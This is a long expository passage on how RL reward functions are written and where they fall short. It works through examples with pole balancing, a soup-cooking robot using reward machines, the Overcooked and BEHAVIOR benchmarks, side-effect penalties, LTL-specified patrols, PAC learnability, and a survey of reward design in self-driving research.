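In pole balancing, changing the discount factor γ changed the agent's attitude to risk. The theorem holds γ fixed, so a designer can't change that attitude through the rewards without also changing which outcomes count as better.

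### Which sequences count

The theorem assumes that the two rewards must agree about every sequence of states and actions, including sequences that can't happen in the environment. If only the possible sequences count, there may be no ties between them to constrain how the two rewards relate. For example, if the agent makes a few choices and then receives a single reward at the end, the designer can replace each possible reward with its square root. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this exception, but reply that the designer would have to know the environment in detail and that the new reward would not work the same way in a different environment.

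Their reply is convincing for rewards tailored to one environment, but less so for a simpler method. The designer can add the running total to the state, like the can counter for the recycling robot, and reward the agent at each step with the increase in the total's square root. When the total rises from 4 to 9, the agent receives 1. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the square root of the final total in any environment. However, the agent then has to learn what to do for every possible total as well as for every condition of the grid.

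A running total does not help with the reliability threshold. Whether a policy has a 99% chance of avoiding a blackout is a fact about many months, and nothing recorded during one month can reveal it. Any reward, even one based on the whole history, gets averaged over the months that might happen. (The same averaging is built into the axioms behind the claim that any goal can be encoded.)

### Algorithms made for these tasks

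These theorems limit what one Markov reward can express, but a learner can use more than one. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for strict priorities, for limits, and for risk measures based on the worst few percent of outcomes. They also sketch a more general method for tasks that the designer can write as a smooth function of several expected returns. The algorithm can estimate each return separately and adjust the policy to increase the function. A worst-case aim isn't smooth where the worst region changes, but the designer can replace it with a smooth approximation.

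So the designer can state the threshold or the attitude to risk directly. That doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn from it, as the constrained agents in RL2Grid showed. Rare disasters are especially hard to learn about because the agent hardly ever sees one. A blackout that happens once in 1,000 months occurs about once in 8.6 million five-minute steps.

A simulated opponent that disconnects lines makes such failures much more common in training. Marot and colleagues report that training against one made agents more robust. But the agent then learns from an inflated failure rate, and it needs the real one to decide how much to spend on safety.

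## Cooking

A recipe has an end point, as a trip to a goal does, but its steps also have to come in the right order. To make a simple soup, for example, the robot fills a pot, boils the soup for ten minutes, serves it and then turns off the stove.

### What the visible kitchen leaves out

Suppose the state records only what a camera could see: whether the soup is in its carton, in the pot or in a bowl on the table, and whether the stove is on. One robot follows the recipe. Another pours the soup into the pot and straight into the bowl without turning on the stove. Both finish with soup on the table and the stove off, so a reward of 1 for reaching that state gives both robots the same score.

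The designer might give the agent a reward of *a* for each minute the pot boils and *b* for serving. Without discounting, boiling the soup for *m* minutes gives a return of *am* + *b*. The designer wants ten minutes to rank above nine, but twenty to rank no higher than ten. The kitchen looks the same in the tenth minute as in the twentieth, so if the tenth minute raises the return, the twentieth does too, and the agent maximizes its return by boiling the soup forever. With discounting, the return still either rises with every extra minute, falls with every extra minute, or never changes.

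The agent's policy depends on the same state, so it can't treat the third minute differently from the tenth. At best it can serve with a fixed probability each minute. If that probability is 10%, it serves about 65% of its soups too early.

Adding memory to the state solves both problems, as the can counter did for the recycling robot. The state only needs to record which step of the recipe comes next. A complete log of the robot's actions would also work, but then no state would occur twice in an episode, and the agent would have far too many states to learn about.

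### A reward machine for soup

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a reward machine to keep track of the next step. A reward machine is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states, is in one of them at a time, and moves between them when certain events happen. Its current state determines what the agent is rewarded for. A separate program, the labeling function, detects events in the kitchen and reports them to the machine. Suppose one event is the beep of a timer, which sounds once, when the soup has boiled for ten minutes.

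| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Robot fills the pot | Filled | 0 |
| Filled | Timer beeps | Boiled | 0 |
| Filled | Robot serves the soup | Failed | 0 |
| Boiled | Robot serves the soup | Served | 0 |
| Served | Stove is off | Finished | 1 |

The episode ends when the machine reaches Failed or Finished. Any other event leaves the machine in its current state and gives a reward of 0. The robot that serves cold soup now earns nothing, while the one that follows the recipe earns 1.

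The table doesn't yet handle spills. If the pot tips over after the beep, the machine stays in Boiled, and the quickest way to finish is to pour in fresh soup and serve it cold. The designer has to add a move from Boiled back to Empty that applies when the pot spills.

The designer also has to decide what "stove is off" means. If it describes the stove's condition, a robot that turns the stove off just before serving finishes one step after serving. If it means the act of turning the knob, the same robot has to relight the stove and turn it off again to get its reward. The recipe's wording fits the second meaning, but most owners would probably be happy with the first.

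### Learning on the combined state

The agent's state is now a pair made up of the visible kitchen and the machine state. Six visible kitchens and four unfinished machine states make 24 pairs, though some can't occur. The next pair and the reward depend only on the current pair and the action, so the reward is Markov again. As Toro Icarte and colleagues point out, any standard algorithm can then learn the task, and one guaranteed to find the best policy for ordinary problems will find it here too.

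This works only if the agent can see the machine state. In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) trained agents to visit letters on a grid in a set order. Agents that could see their progress learned the task. Agents trained with an earlier system, which tracked progress but didn't show it to them, failed to learn it reliably.

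The machine also lets the agent learn more from each step. Suppose the robot turns off the stove before it has filled the pot. This earns nothing, but the program can look up what the same action would have earned in every other machine state. In Served, it would have earned 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues train the agent on all these imagined experiences along with the real one. They prove that Q-learning still finds the best policy. This holds because the kitchen works the same way whatever state the machine is in.

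They also tried learning a separate skill for each move of the machine. This can be fast but may miss the best policy, because each skill completes its own step as quickly as possible. The robot would fill the pot at the nearest tap even if another tap is next to the stove.

A reward that arrives only at the end is sparse, but the machine can also supply shaping reward. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) gives each machine state a potential, calculated as if every move between states took a single step. With a discount of 0.9 per move, the four unfinished states of the soup machine get potentials of 0.656, 0.729, 0.81 and 0.9. If γ is 0.99 for the agent's own steps, the agent gains about 0.066 for filling the pot, loses 0.007 for each idle step before that, and loses 0.729 for serving cold soup. This shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies, because it has the potential-based form from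 the navigation case.

### Counting, temperatures and plain English

A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can only count up to a fixed limit. A recipe with three onions needs a few extra states to count them. The instruction "serve as many bowls as there are guests" needs a new state for every possible number of guests, so no single machine can cover them all. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (2025) lets the designer write a counter with an upper limit, for example to track the number of boxes still to collect, and then expands the counter into ordinary machine states.

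Donnelly and colleagues go further by storing numbers as variables. In their main test, the agent read a number from 1 to 10, visited two letters, and then had to visit a third letter that many times. It learned the task for all ten numbers. Two versions of a rival machine with counters failed for every number above 3 because their designers had only defined the numbers up to 3. Within that range, one of them learned faster than the new machine. The result therefore shows a difference in how much the designer has to write rather than in how well the agent learns. If the numbers have no upper limit, there may be infinitely many combined states, and the guarantee for Q-learning no longer applies.

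*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the need for a labeling function by letting a machine test numbers in the state directly. The move to Boiled, for example, could require a temperature above 95 degrees. The paper also describes an algorithm that infers the machine from the rewards the agent receives, starting with one state and revising the machine whenever the predicted reward is wrong. This helps an agent make sense of an existing reward, but a designer without one still has to write it.

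A language model can do some of this writing. Parac and Ardon used one to turn English instructions into reward machines, and in 114 of 120 runs the result was equivalent to an expert's. They then trained agents with the expert-written machines and used the same model, which can also interpret images, to detect the events. When the task was to visit three colored triangles in order, these agents always succeeded, while the best method without a reward machine succeeded 31% of the time.

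Recognizing the events was harder in some tasks. When a robot arm had to close a drawer and a window and lock them again, it succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 97% when the labels were always correct. The model was least reliable at telling whether a drawer or window was closed, and it might have similar trouble with a stove knob. (Designers can also state the order of events in temporal logic, which the patrol case uses for tasks without end.)

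### Overcooked: points per dish

Two well-known test beds for cooking specify the task in different ways. Overcooked is based on a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. According to *GARDEN* (2026), the team gets 20 points for each dish it delivers. The designer doesn't need a reward machine, because the simulator tracks what is in each pot and the cooks can't collect a soup before it is ready.

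The reward is sparse, though. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) reports that a standard learner could not learn one of the kitchen layouts within a million steps from delivery points alone. According to *GARDEN*, the built-in shaping reward adds 3 points for each ingredient put into a pot, 3 for fetching a dish at the right time, and 5 for collecting the finished soup. A soup with three onions therefore earns 17 points before delivery.

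This shaping is not potential-based, because the cooks keep the 17 points even if they never deliver the soup. Suppose one pair delivers four soups, while another delivers three and leaves three more on the counter. The first pair leads 80 to 60 on deliveries alone, but the second leads 162 to 148 once the shaping reward is added.

Designers often avoid this by gradually reducing the shaping reward to zero during training, as *CooT* (2025) describes. By contrast, *VS-Bench* (2025), which tests models that read images and text, includes progress in the task metric. A soup earns 10 points before delivery and another 10 when it reaches the service desk, so two undelivered soups score as much as one delivered soup.

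*DuoCook* (2026) comes closer to running a restaurant. Delivering an ordered dish earns 20 points plus a tip for speed, while a dish that nobody ordered earns nothing. A multiplier on the tip grows with successive deliveries, so the reward is Markov only if the state includes the multiplier. Because scoring rules differ so much between versions, a score in one is weak evidence of performance in another.

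### BEHAVIOR: conditions on the final scene

BEHAVIOR is a set of household activities for a simulated robot with two arms. Its designers specify a task as a list of logical conditions on the scene. For the soup, these could be that the soup is cooked and in the bowl, the bowl is on the table and the stove is off. If the simulator records "cooked" as a property of the soup, the final scene can show whether the soup has been on the stove. According to *RoboHarness* (2026), an episode ends when the goal is met or time runs out.

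The main score, the Q-score, gives partial credit. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) describes it as the percentage of sub-goals completed. Partial credit can rank unfinished attempts strangely. If each of the four soup conditions counts for a quarter, a robot that serves cold soup without touching the stove scores 0.75. A robot that has boiled the soup properly but still has it in the pot on a lit stove scores 0.25, although it is much closer to a good meal.

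*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists the official results of the 2026 challenge, which had 100 tasks. The winning system had a Q-score of 0.683 and fully completed 48.2% of its attempts, so the attempts it didn't complete must have averaged about 0.39. The 2025 winner scored 0.260 and fully completed 12.4%, on 50 tasks with more generous time limits. He, Ye and colleagues came second in 2026 with 0.615. They scored 0.588 on the 50 tasks from 2025 under the tighter limits, so most of the improvement is not due to easier tasks.

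Scores on the published test scenes can be higher than on the hidden ones. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 0.641 for the A²-MEAS system on the published scenes, while the official table lists 0.498 for an entry of that name. The two scores may come from different versions of the system.

The conditions measure performance on the task, and a team can train its robot however it likes. He and his colleagues trained theirs mainly to imitate 20,000 human demonstrations. Similar camera images can require different actions at different stages of a task, so they still had to make up for the robot's lack of memory. They divided each task into 5 to 15 stages and trained a separate network to estimate the current one. This estimate plays much the same role as the state of a reward machine. Replacing a simple clock with this estimate raised the share of completed attempts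 from 25.2% to 26.9%.

The two test beds leave out different parts of the soup recipe:

| What the owner wants | Overcooked | Final-scene conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Soup boils before serving | The game's rules ensure it | Covered if the simulator records it |
| Soup reaches the table | 20 points | Covered |
| Stove is off afterwards | Not covered | Covered if someone lists it |
| Robot works quickly | More dishes per episode | Only a time limit |
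| Nothing breaks on the way | Not covered | Not covered unless it shows at the end and someone lists it |

### Wishes nobody wrote down

Robots often complete tasks in ways their owners would object to. *SafeStage* (2026) tested four robot policies and found that in 23.9% of all attempts the robot completed the task but broke a safety requirement. A general reminder to be safe helped only a little. *SafeManip* (2026) found at least one safety violation in 29% to 42% of attempts on RoboCasa365, depending on the policy, and some of these attempts counted as successes. *OopsieVerse* (2026), which measures damage in simulation, found that one robot policy had high success rates but frequently damaged things.

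Designers can add a penalty for damage, but they must then decide how large to make it, a question Littman and his coauthors raised in 2017 about scuffed walls and dropped forks. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for the soup, each minute subtracts 0.01, and the job takes 30 minutes, for a total reward of 0.70. If sweeping a fork onto the floor saves the robot five minutes, the penalty for a dropped fork must be more than 0.05 to prevent it. If getting the ladle out of the drawer always carries a 5% risk of dropping a fork, a penalty above 14 makes it better not to cook at all.

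Any price between 0.05 and 14 avoids both mistakes. The exact price still affects how carefully the robot moves, but a rough guess will probably do for one fork. The bigger difficulty is that a kitchen contains hundreds of things the robot could drop, scratch, burn or leave open, and the designer has to think of each one. (Another approach is to learn the reward from people's comparisons, which the case of software and proofs takes up.)

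The list also needs a definition of damage. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* proposes judging contact by its consequences, because a robot that touches a mattress while picking something up off a bed does no harm. This rule catches damage that a list of forbidden movements would miss, but someone still has to decide which consequences are bad.

### Penalties for side effects

A side-effect penalty is meant to make the list unnecessary by penalizing the robot for changing things in general. The simplest version counts the differences between the kitchen now and the kitchen at the start. But that count includes changes made by other people, so if a guest opens a bottle of wine, the robot has a reason to take the bottle away and put the cork back.

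The designer can instead compare the kitchen with how it would look by now if the robot had done nothing. The robot is then no longer penalized for the open bottle, provided it can predict what the guest would have done. But the soup on the table counts as a change, because it wouldn't be there without the robot. If the episode continues after serving and the penalty applies at every step, the robot may do best to collect the reward for serving and then pour the soup away.

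Both versions also treat a moved chair like a broken plate. A more selective penalty applies only when the robot loses the ability to achieve something. The robot can put a chair back, so it isn't penalized for moving one, but it is penalized for breaking a plate, which it can't mend. Skalse and Abate cite work on side effects by Krakovna, Turner and others, and consider it natural to express such tasks in terms of what is possible.

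However, cooking is irreversible too. Suppose the soup uses three onions, and the robot receives a penalty of p for each thing it can't restore. Cooking is then worth 0.70 − 3p, so p has to be below about 0.23 or the robot won't cook. Breaking a plate also carries a penalty of p, so even with p close to 0.23, the robot will break one whenever that saves more than about 23 minutes. With a lower p, it will break one to save less time. The designer could exempt the onions, but that means writing a list of permitted changes, which may be shorter than the list of forbidden ones. The penalty also depends on what the robot can restore, which may not match what the owner cares about. The robot receives no penalty for scuffing a wall if it knows how to repaint it, even if it never does.

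### Always being able to go back

Some instructions require the robot to keep something possible, such as "always be able to undo this" or "always be able to return to the start". The robot can follow them without ever going back. Whether it does follow them depends on what could happen, and so on how the environment works, whereas an ordinary reward depends on what does happen. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal and write them as rewards that may depend on the environment's transition probabilities as well as on the state and action.

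They prove that, for any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies exactly as the modal task does. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal task's dependence on the environment never affects the ranking.

The first half is easy to prove. The way the kitchen works determines which actions lead to states the robot can't return from, so a designer who knows how it works can write the resulting numbers into an ordinary reward.

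Two kitchens illustrate the second half. Both have a pantry, and they differ only in that the second kitchen's pantry door locks behind the robot. The task gives −1 for entering a place the robot can't get back from, and 0 otherwise. One robot stays in the kitchen, and another walks into the pantry and stays there. They should tie in the first kitchen, and the pantry robot should rank lower in the second. But neither robot ever tries to leave the pantry, so each goes through exactly the same states and actions in both kitchens. Any ordinary reward therefore gives each robot the same return in both, so it can't make them tie in the first kitchen and also rank the pantry robot lower in the second.

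Skalse and Abate argue that the first half isn't enough to make ordinary rewards satisfactory. To write the reward, the designer would have to list every state from which the robot can still return. That takes a lot of work. It also requires detailed knowledge of the environment, as the tailored rewards in the discussion of risk do, and people who use reinforcement learning often lack that knowledge.

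The argument is strong for a robot that has to work in strangers' homes but weaker for a simulator, where a program can often make the list by searching backward from the start. The designer then needs only an accurate model, whereas a reward for copying the right policy requires knowing the answer in advance. Skalse and Abate reply that a method that requires a model is arguably not reinforcement learning, but this objection is about terminology and matters little to a designer who has a good simulator.

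The second half also depends on what the state includes. If the state records whether the pantry door locks, a single ordinary reward can penalize entering the pantry only when the door locks. This resembles adding memory for the soup recipe, but there the designer could tell from the recipe what to record. Here, almost anything about a kitchen could affect whether the robot can undo an action, such as a weak shelf or a drain without a strainer.

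A learner could instead estimate how the environment works and calculate the modal reward from its estimates. Skalse and Abate outline a method for a wide class of modal tasks and cite existing algorithms for some of them. But the estimates are least reliable for actions the robot hasn't tried. A robot that hasn't seen similar doors elsewhere may have to lock itself in the pantry to learn that the door locks.

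## Endless patrols

A security robot has to keep visiting two posts, A and B, forever, and it must never enter C, a pit it can't climb out of. The reward machine for the soup recipe could give its reward when the recipe was finished, but a patrol never finishes. However well the robot has done so far, it may fall into the pit on the next step or stop visiting one of the posts.

### Writing the task in temporal logic

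Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing what happens over an infinite sequence of steps. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for specifying how computer systems should behave. Besides "and" (∧) and "not" (¬), the patrol needs only two of its operators:

- G p means that p is true at every step from now on ("always").
- F p means that p is true now or at some later step ("eventually").

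Combined, GF A means that at every step a visit to A still lies ahead, which is only possible if the robot visits A infinitely often. The whole task is

GF A ∧ GF B ∧ G ¬C

The order of the operators matters, because FG A means the robot eventually stays at A for good. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write the task of balancing a pole as G up, and the task of swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there as FG up.

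A policy's value is the probability that its run satisfies the formula. This ranks all policies, but it ignores pace. A robot that reaches a post every ten steps, one that takes a thousand steps, and one that doubles its wait after each visit all have a value of 1. An owner who wants hourly visits has to write the deadline into the formula.

The formula also can't compare patrols if every route carries at least some fixed risk of a fall at each step. Every robot then eventually falls, so its value is 0, just as every pole balancer that eventually fails gets −1 from the undiscounted failure reward.

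### An automaton for infinite runs

A program can translate the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite runs. Some of its moves count as accepting, and it accepts a run if accepting moves occur infinitely often.

| Automaton state | Event | Next state | Accepting move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for A | Robot reaches A | Waiting for B | Yes |
| Waiting for B | Robot reaches B | Waiting for A | Yes |
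| Waiting for A or B | Robot enters C | Failed | No |
| Failed | Anything | Failed | No |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged. The accepting moves alternate between the posts, so they can go on forever only if the robot keeps visiting both and never enters C.

As with a reward machine, the agent's state includes the automaton's state, so a reward of 1 for each accepting move is Markov. If the designer instead gave 1 for every step spent at a post, the robot could collect reward by standing at A forever.

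### A slow route and a fast route

Suppose the robot can get from one post to the other by walking around the pit or by crossing it on a plank. Walking around takes ten steps and is perfectly safe. Crossing on the plank takes one step, but the robot has a 1% chance of falling in. Either way, it uses its first step to get onto the route. The designer gives a reward of 1 for each accepting move.

The slow route returns

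γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + … = γ¹⁰/(1 − γ¹⁰)

On the plank, the robot completes its k-th crossing only if it hasn't fallen on any of the first k, which has probability 0.99ᵏ. The expected return is therefore

0.99γ + (0.99γ)² + … = 0.99γ/(1 − 0.99γ)

| | Slow route | Plank |
|---|---|---|
| Return at γ = 0.99 | 9.5 | 49.3 |
| Return at γ = 0.9985 | 66.1 | 86.1 |
| Return at γ = 0.999 | 99.5 | 90.0 |
| Probability of patrolling forever | 1 | 0 |

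At γ = 0.99, the plank looks about five times as good, even though the robot is certain to fall eventually, on average at the hundredth crossing. As in pole balancing, this discount acts like a 1% chance of interruption at each step, so the plank only doubles the risk already included in the return.

The slow route has the higher return when γ¹⁰ is greater than 0.99γ, so γ has to be above about 0.9989. If the risk of falling is 0.1% per crossing, γ has to be above 0.99989, and if it is 0.01%, above 0.999989. No γ below 1 is high enough for every possible risk, and the designer usually doesn't know the risk.

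A penalty for falling has the same difficulty. At γ = 0.99, a penalty a little above 80 is enough to make the slow route better when the risk is 1%. The penalty has to be about 900 when the risk is 0.1%, and about 9,000 when the risk is 0.01%.

### Average reward and one-off risks

Average reward gets this example right. The robot averages 0.1 per step on the slow route and 0 on the plank, because it eventually falls off the plank and spends the rest of its infinite run in the pit. This holds for any nonzero risk per crossing.

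But average reward can fail when the danger comes only once. Suppose the plank is sound, but the robot has to pass a gate to reach it, and half the time the gate tips the robot into the pit. The fast route then averages 0.5 per step, compared with 0.1 for the slow one, although it satisfies the formula only half the time. A robot maximizing average reward would risk the gate as long as it failed less than 90% of the time. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use the same comparison to argue that the frequency of reward is the wrong thing to measure.

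### Ending the run at random

Hahn and his colleagues make the robot's pace irrelevant. After each accepting move, the simulation stops with a small probability 1 − ζ and counts the run as a success. The agent maximizes its chance of success. A robot that keeps visiting the posts is certain to succeed, however slowly it walks, but one that falls into the pit can no longer succeed.

With ζ = 0.99, the slow route succeeds with probability 1, so it is better than both the plank with a 1% risk and the plank behind the gate, which each succeed with probability of about 0.5.

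Hahn and colleagues prove that this works for any LTL formula in an environment with finitely many states and actions. If ζ is above some threshold below 1, a policy that maximizes the chance of success also maximizes the chance of satisfying the formula. If some policy can satisfy the formula with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 works. Some formulas, such as FG A, need an automaton that guesses when the final stay at A begins. The agent makes this guess as an extra action, and the proof uses a kind of automaton that stops guessing once accepting moves start.

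The threshold matters when no policy is certain to satisfy the formula. Suppose the slow route also has a gate that permanently jams 10% of the time, leaving the robot stuck. The table gives each route's chance of success.

| | Slow route with gate | Plank, 1% risk | Plank, 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ζ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| ζ = 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| ζ = 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
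| Chance of satisfying the formula | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

With ζ = 0.99, the slow route correctly beats the plank when the plank carries a 1% risk but loses when the risk is 0.1%. The designer again has to set a number whose safe values depend on unknown probabilities. Even above the threshold, the theorem guarantees only that the best policy is right, so the reward may still rank imperfect policies wrongly.

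Hahn and his colleagues tested the method on 21 small problems with up to 122 states, and a program given the true probabilities confirmed the learned success rates. In one problem, the agent chooses between a path with many accepting moves that eventually stop and the correct path, where accepting moves start late but continue forever. Any ζ works here in theory, but after 20,000 episodes of Q-learning with a low ζ, the two paths looked equally good and the agent chose between them at random. It settled on the correct path only when ζ was high.

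A high ζ also delays feedback, because the agent gets no reward until the simulation stops. On the safe slow route with ζ = 0.99, that takes 100 visits on average, or about 1,000 steps. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) address this delay in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* by discounting only on steps that earn a reward. In the patrol, the agent can earn 1 − ζ at each visit, with each reward counting ζ times as much as the one before. The expected return equals the earlier chance of success, but the agent gets feedback at every visit.

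### Where the robot can always recover

Average reward does better in environments without traps. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, show how to translate a formula into an average reward under three assumptions:

- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- No bad start can spoil the formula, so a run that satisfies it still does after any finite sequence of events is added at the front.
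- The agent can make any guesses the automaton needs without lowering its best chance of satisfying the formula.

In such an environment, the best chance of satisfying the formula is either 0 or 1, so the agent never faces the choice it had at the gate between frequent visits and guaranteed ones.

The automaton can still get stuck even if the robot can't. For the formula "eventually stay at A forever, or eventually stay away from A forever", an automaton that has entered the branch for one option can't switch to the other. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that resets the automaton and carries a penalty. If the penalty is large enough, a version of Q-learning for average reward converges to a policy with the best chance of satisfying the formula. The size required again depends on the environment.

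The patrol violates two of these assumptions, because the robot can't leave the pit and entering it even once makes the formula false. The theorem would cover an easier task in which the robot can climb out and only has to eventually stop falling in, with FG ¬C in place of G ¬C.

The same paper lets a designer add a second aim, such as saving energy, that counts only among policies that satisfy the formula. In one example, the agent has to keep returning to one room but earns reward only in another. If it stays k steps in the rewarding room between visits to the first, its average reward per step is k/(k + 2), so longer stays are always better. The best policy keeps lengthening its stays, which requires infinite memory. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) describes a similar conflict under discounting, where the agent can get arbitrarily close to the best return but never reach it. A patrol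 robot rewarded for resting would likewise visit its posts less and less often while still satisfying the formula.

### Translations that work in every environment

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* whether a task can be translated into a reward without using numbers that depend on the environment. In their setting, the designer knows the states, the actions, the starting state and each state's labels, but not the transition probabilities. Every policy that is optimal for the reward must also be optimal for the task, whatever those probabilities are.

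With discounting, no such reward exists even for "eventually reach the goal" or "never enter C". The proof needs only four states and covers every discount factor γ below 1, as well as rewards that depend on the whole history. For any proposed reward, the environment's probabilities can be chosen so that the policy most likely to reach the goal takes a very long time to get there. A quicker policy then scores higher under discounting, even though it is slightly less likely to reach the goal.

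With average reward, a simple reward machine handles both reaching a goal and avoiding C. It gives 1 per step once the agent has reached the goal, or 1 per step until the agent enters C, so the average equals the probability of success. But Alur and colleagues proved that no single machine that reads only labels, such as "at A", works in every environment for GF A, the task of visiting A infinitely often. Whatever rewards the machine gives, visits that are certain but rare can average less than visits that are frequent but uncertain.

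They left open whether a machine built for a particular set of states and actions could succeed. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le et al., 2024) proved that it can for any LTL formula, if there are finitely many states and actions and the agent can observe the state. The machine remembers every transition it has seen. It gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent follows a loop that, as far as those transitions show, would satisfy the formula if followed forever.

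A robot on the slow route therefore eventually earns 1 per step instead of 0.1. A robot on the plank also earns 1 per step at first, but it earns nothing after it falls, so its average is 0. A policy's average reward never exceeds its chance of satisfying the formula, and the best possible average equals the best possible chance.

The drawback is the size of the machine. With 20 possible transitions between pairs of locations and automaton states, there are more than a million sets of transitions it might have to record. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing how likely they are, a machine about the size of the automaton is enough.

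Le and colleagues also show that some memory is unavoidable. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. After the visit it drives around forever, just like a car that never visits, so any Markov reward gives both cars the same long-run average. This holds even if the designer knows all the probabilities.

### What finite experience can guarantee

Even when the reward is correct, there is still the question of how much experience the agent needs. The usual standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. Given a tolerance ε and an acceptable failure probability δ, the algorithm must return a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it uses must depend only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions.

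Yang, Littman and Carbin proved that an LTL formula has such a guarantee across all finite environments if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which one can always tell whether a run satisfies it. "Stay at A for the next two steps" meets this condition, but the patrol doesn't. Formulas that fail the condition have no such guarantee even if the learner can try any action in any state any number of times.

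Their argument uses two environments that look alike. In the patrol's terms, the robot stands before a door with two buttons. One button opens the door with probability p at each press, and the other drops the robot into the pit with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. Always pressing the right button eventually opens the door with certainty, but until the robot has seen either event, it can only guess which button that is. To keep the chance of a wrong choice below δ, the learner needs at least

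log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, that is about 160 when p is 1%, and about 16,000 when p is 0.01%. No fixed number is enough for every p. Yang and colleagues ran several published algorithms, including the one by Hahn and his colleagues, and found that the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell.

Discounted rewards do have PAC guarantees. A very rare transition hardly changes a discounted return, so the learner can safely overlook it. Discounting favored the plank for the same reason, so a designer can't simply use it to get the guarantee for the original task.

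Yang and his colleagues list several ways around their result. One is to know more about the environment, such as a lower bound on the probability of any possible transition. Another is to set a deadline. The task "Patrol for 10,000 steps, and never take more than 20 to reach the next post" does have a guarantee, and because robots wear out, it may be closer to what the owner wants.

A weaker guarantee is possible without a deadline. Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems, with γ = 1 − 1/k at stage k and ever smaller tolerances. With probability 1, every policy after some stage is optimal. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, get a similar result without using rewards. Their algorithm tries 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on as the smallest transition probability, until the value is low enough. They prove the result for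 the task of reaching a goal in a finite environment that the learner can restart. Other LTL tasks reduce to this one, because the agent has to reach a part of the environment where it can satisfy the formula with certainty.

Good policies appeared quickly in the tests. But the user can't tell when the algorithm has reached the stage after which all its policies are optimal, because that stage depends on the true probabilities and on the gap between the best policy and the next best.

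### Refining a specification automatically

Other recent work makes logical specifications easier to use, mostly for tasks that end. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, start from the observation that a specification can be correct but too coarse to learn from. Their program, AutoSpec, turns the task into a graph in which each edge means "reach this region while avoiding that one". When the agent does badly on an edge, AutoSpec tries four repairs in turn:

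1. Shrink the target region or the safe region, using the states the agent reached or failed in.
2. Add a waypoint.
3. Remove starting points from which the agent failed.
4. Add another path to the target.

In an example with nine rooms, part of the middle region is a trap. AutoSpec detects that attempts starting there fail and removes that part from the region.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. The refined specification can be stricter, though, so a repair can rule out good policies the agent hadn't discovered yet. AutoSpec also can't add a requirement the designer forgot, such as avoiding C.

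The method covers only tasks that end, but a designer could apply it to a single lap from A to B and back. A policy that completes 99% of its laps would then look excellent, even though it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 in a row.

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also deals with finite runs, where several agents each have their own formula and get a reward at the end. After training, the method runs the learned policies again and calculates confidence intervals for how often they satisfy the formulas. This tests the policies without showing that they are the best, so it doesn't need a PAC guarantee. The same test can't certify an endless patrol, because every test run stops before the formula can be judged true or false.

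All these translations assume that the robot receives a signal when it is at A, B or C. A robot that mistook the pit for a post would count each approach to it as progress. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) drops this assumption for finite tasks. Its agent is given the rule but has to learn from raw observations what the rule's symbols mean. The automaton is part of the neural network, so errors in following the rule also train the agent to recognize the symbols.

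## Driving: how reward functions are written and checked

A self-driving car has to reach its destination without crashing, obey the law and keep its passengers comfortable. Its reward function has to combine a goal, a failure condition and several ongoing penalties, while most of the earlier cases involved only one or two of these. Driving is also the area where researchers have most closely studied how people write reward functions in practice.

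*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. Only one of the ten described its task completely. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to ask the researchers for details such as the discount factor or the conditions that end an episode.

### Eight checks

They applied eight checks. A reward that fails one of the first four is flawed, while the last four only warn of possible trouble.

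| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers clearly pay for a way of driving, and 2 more arguably do |
| Order of outcomes | A crash returns more than staying parked | 7 of the 9 rewards that allow the calculation |
| Risk | The car would set out at a crash risk that people wouldn't accept | All 9 |
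| Loopholes | The trained car does something unwanted that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| Missing outcomes | The reward leaves out something that matters, such as comfort | No count |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward by watching trained agents | All 8 papers whose authors explained their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the task | 9 of 10 |

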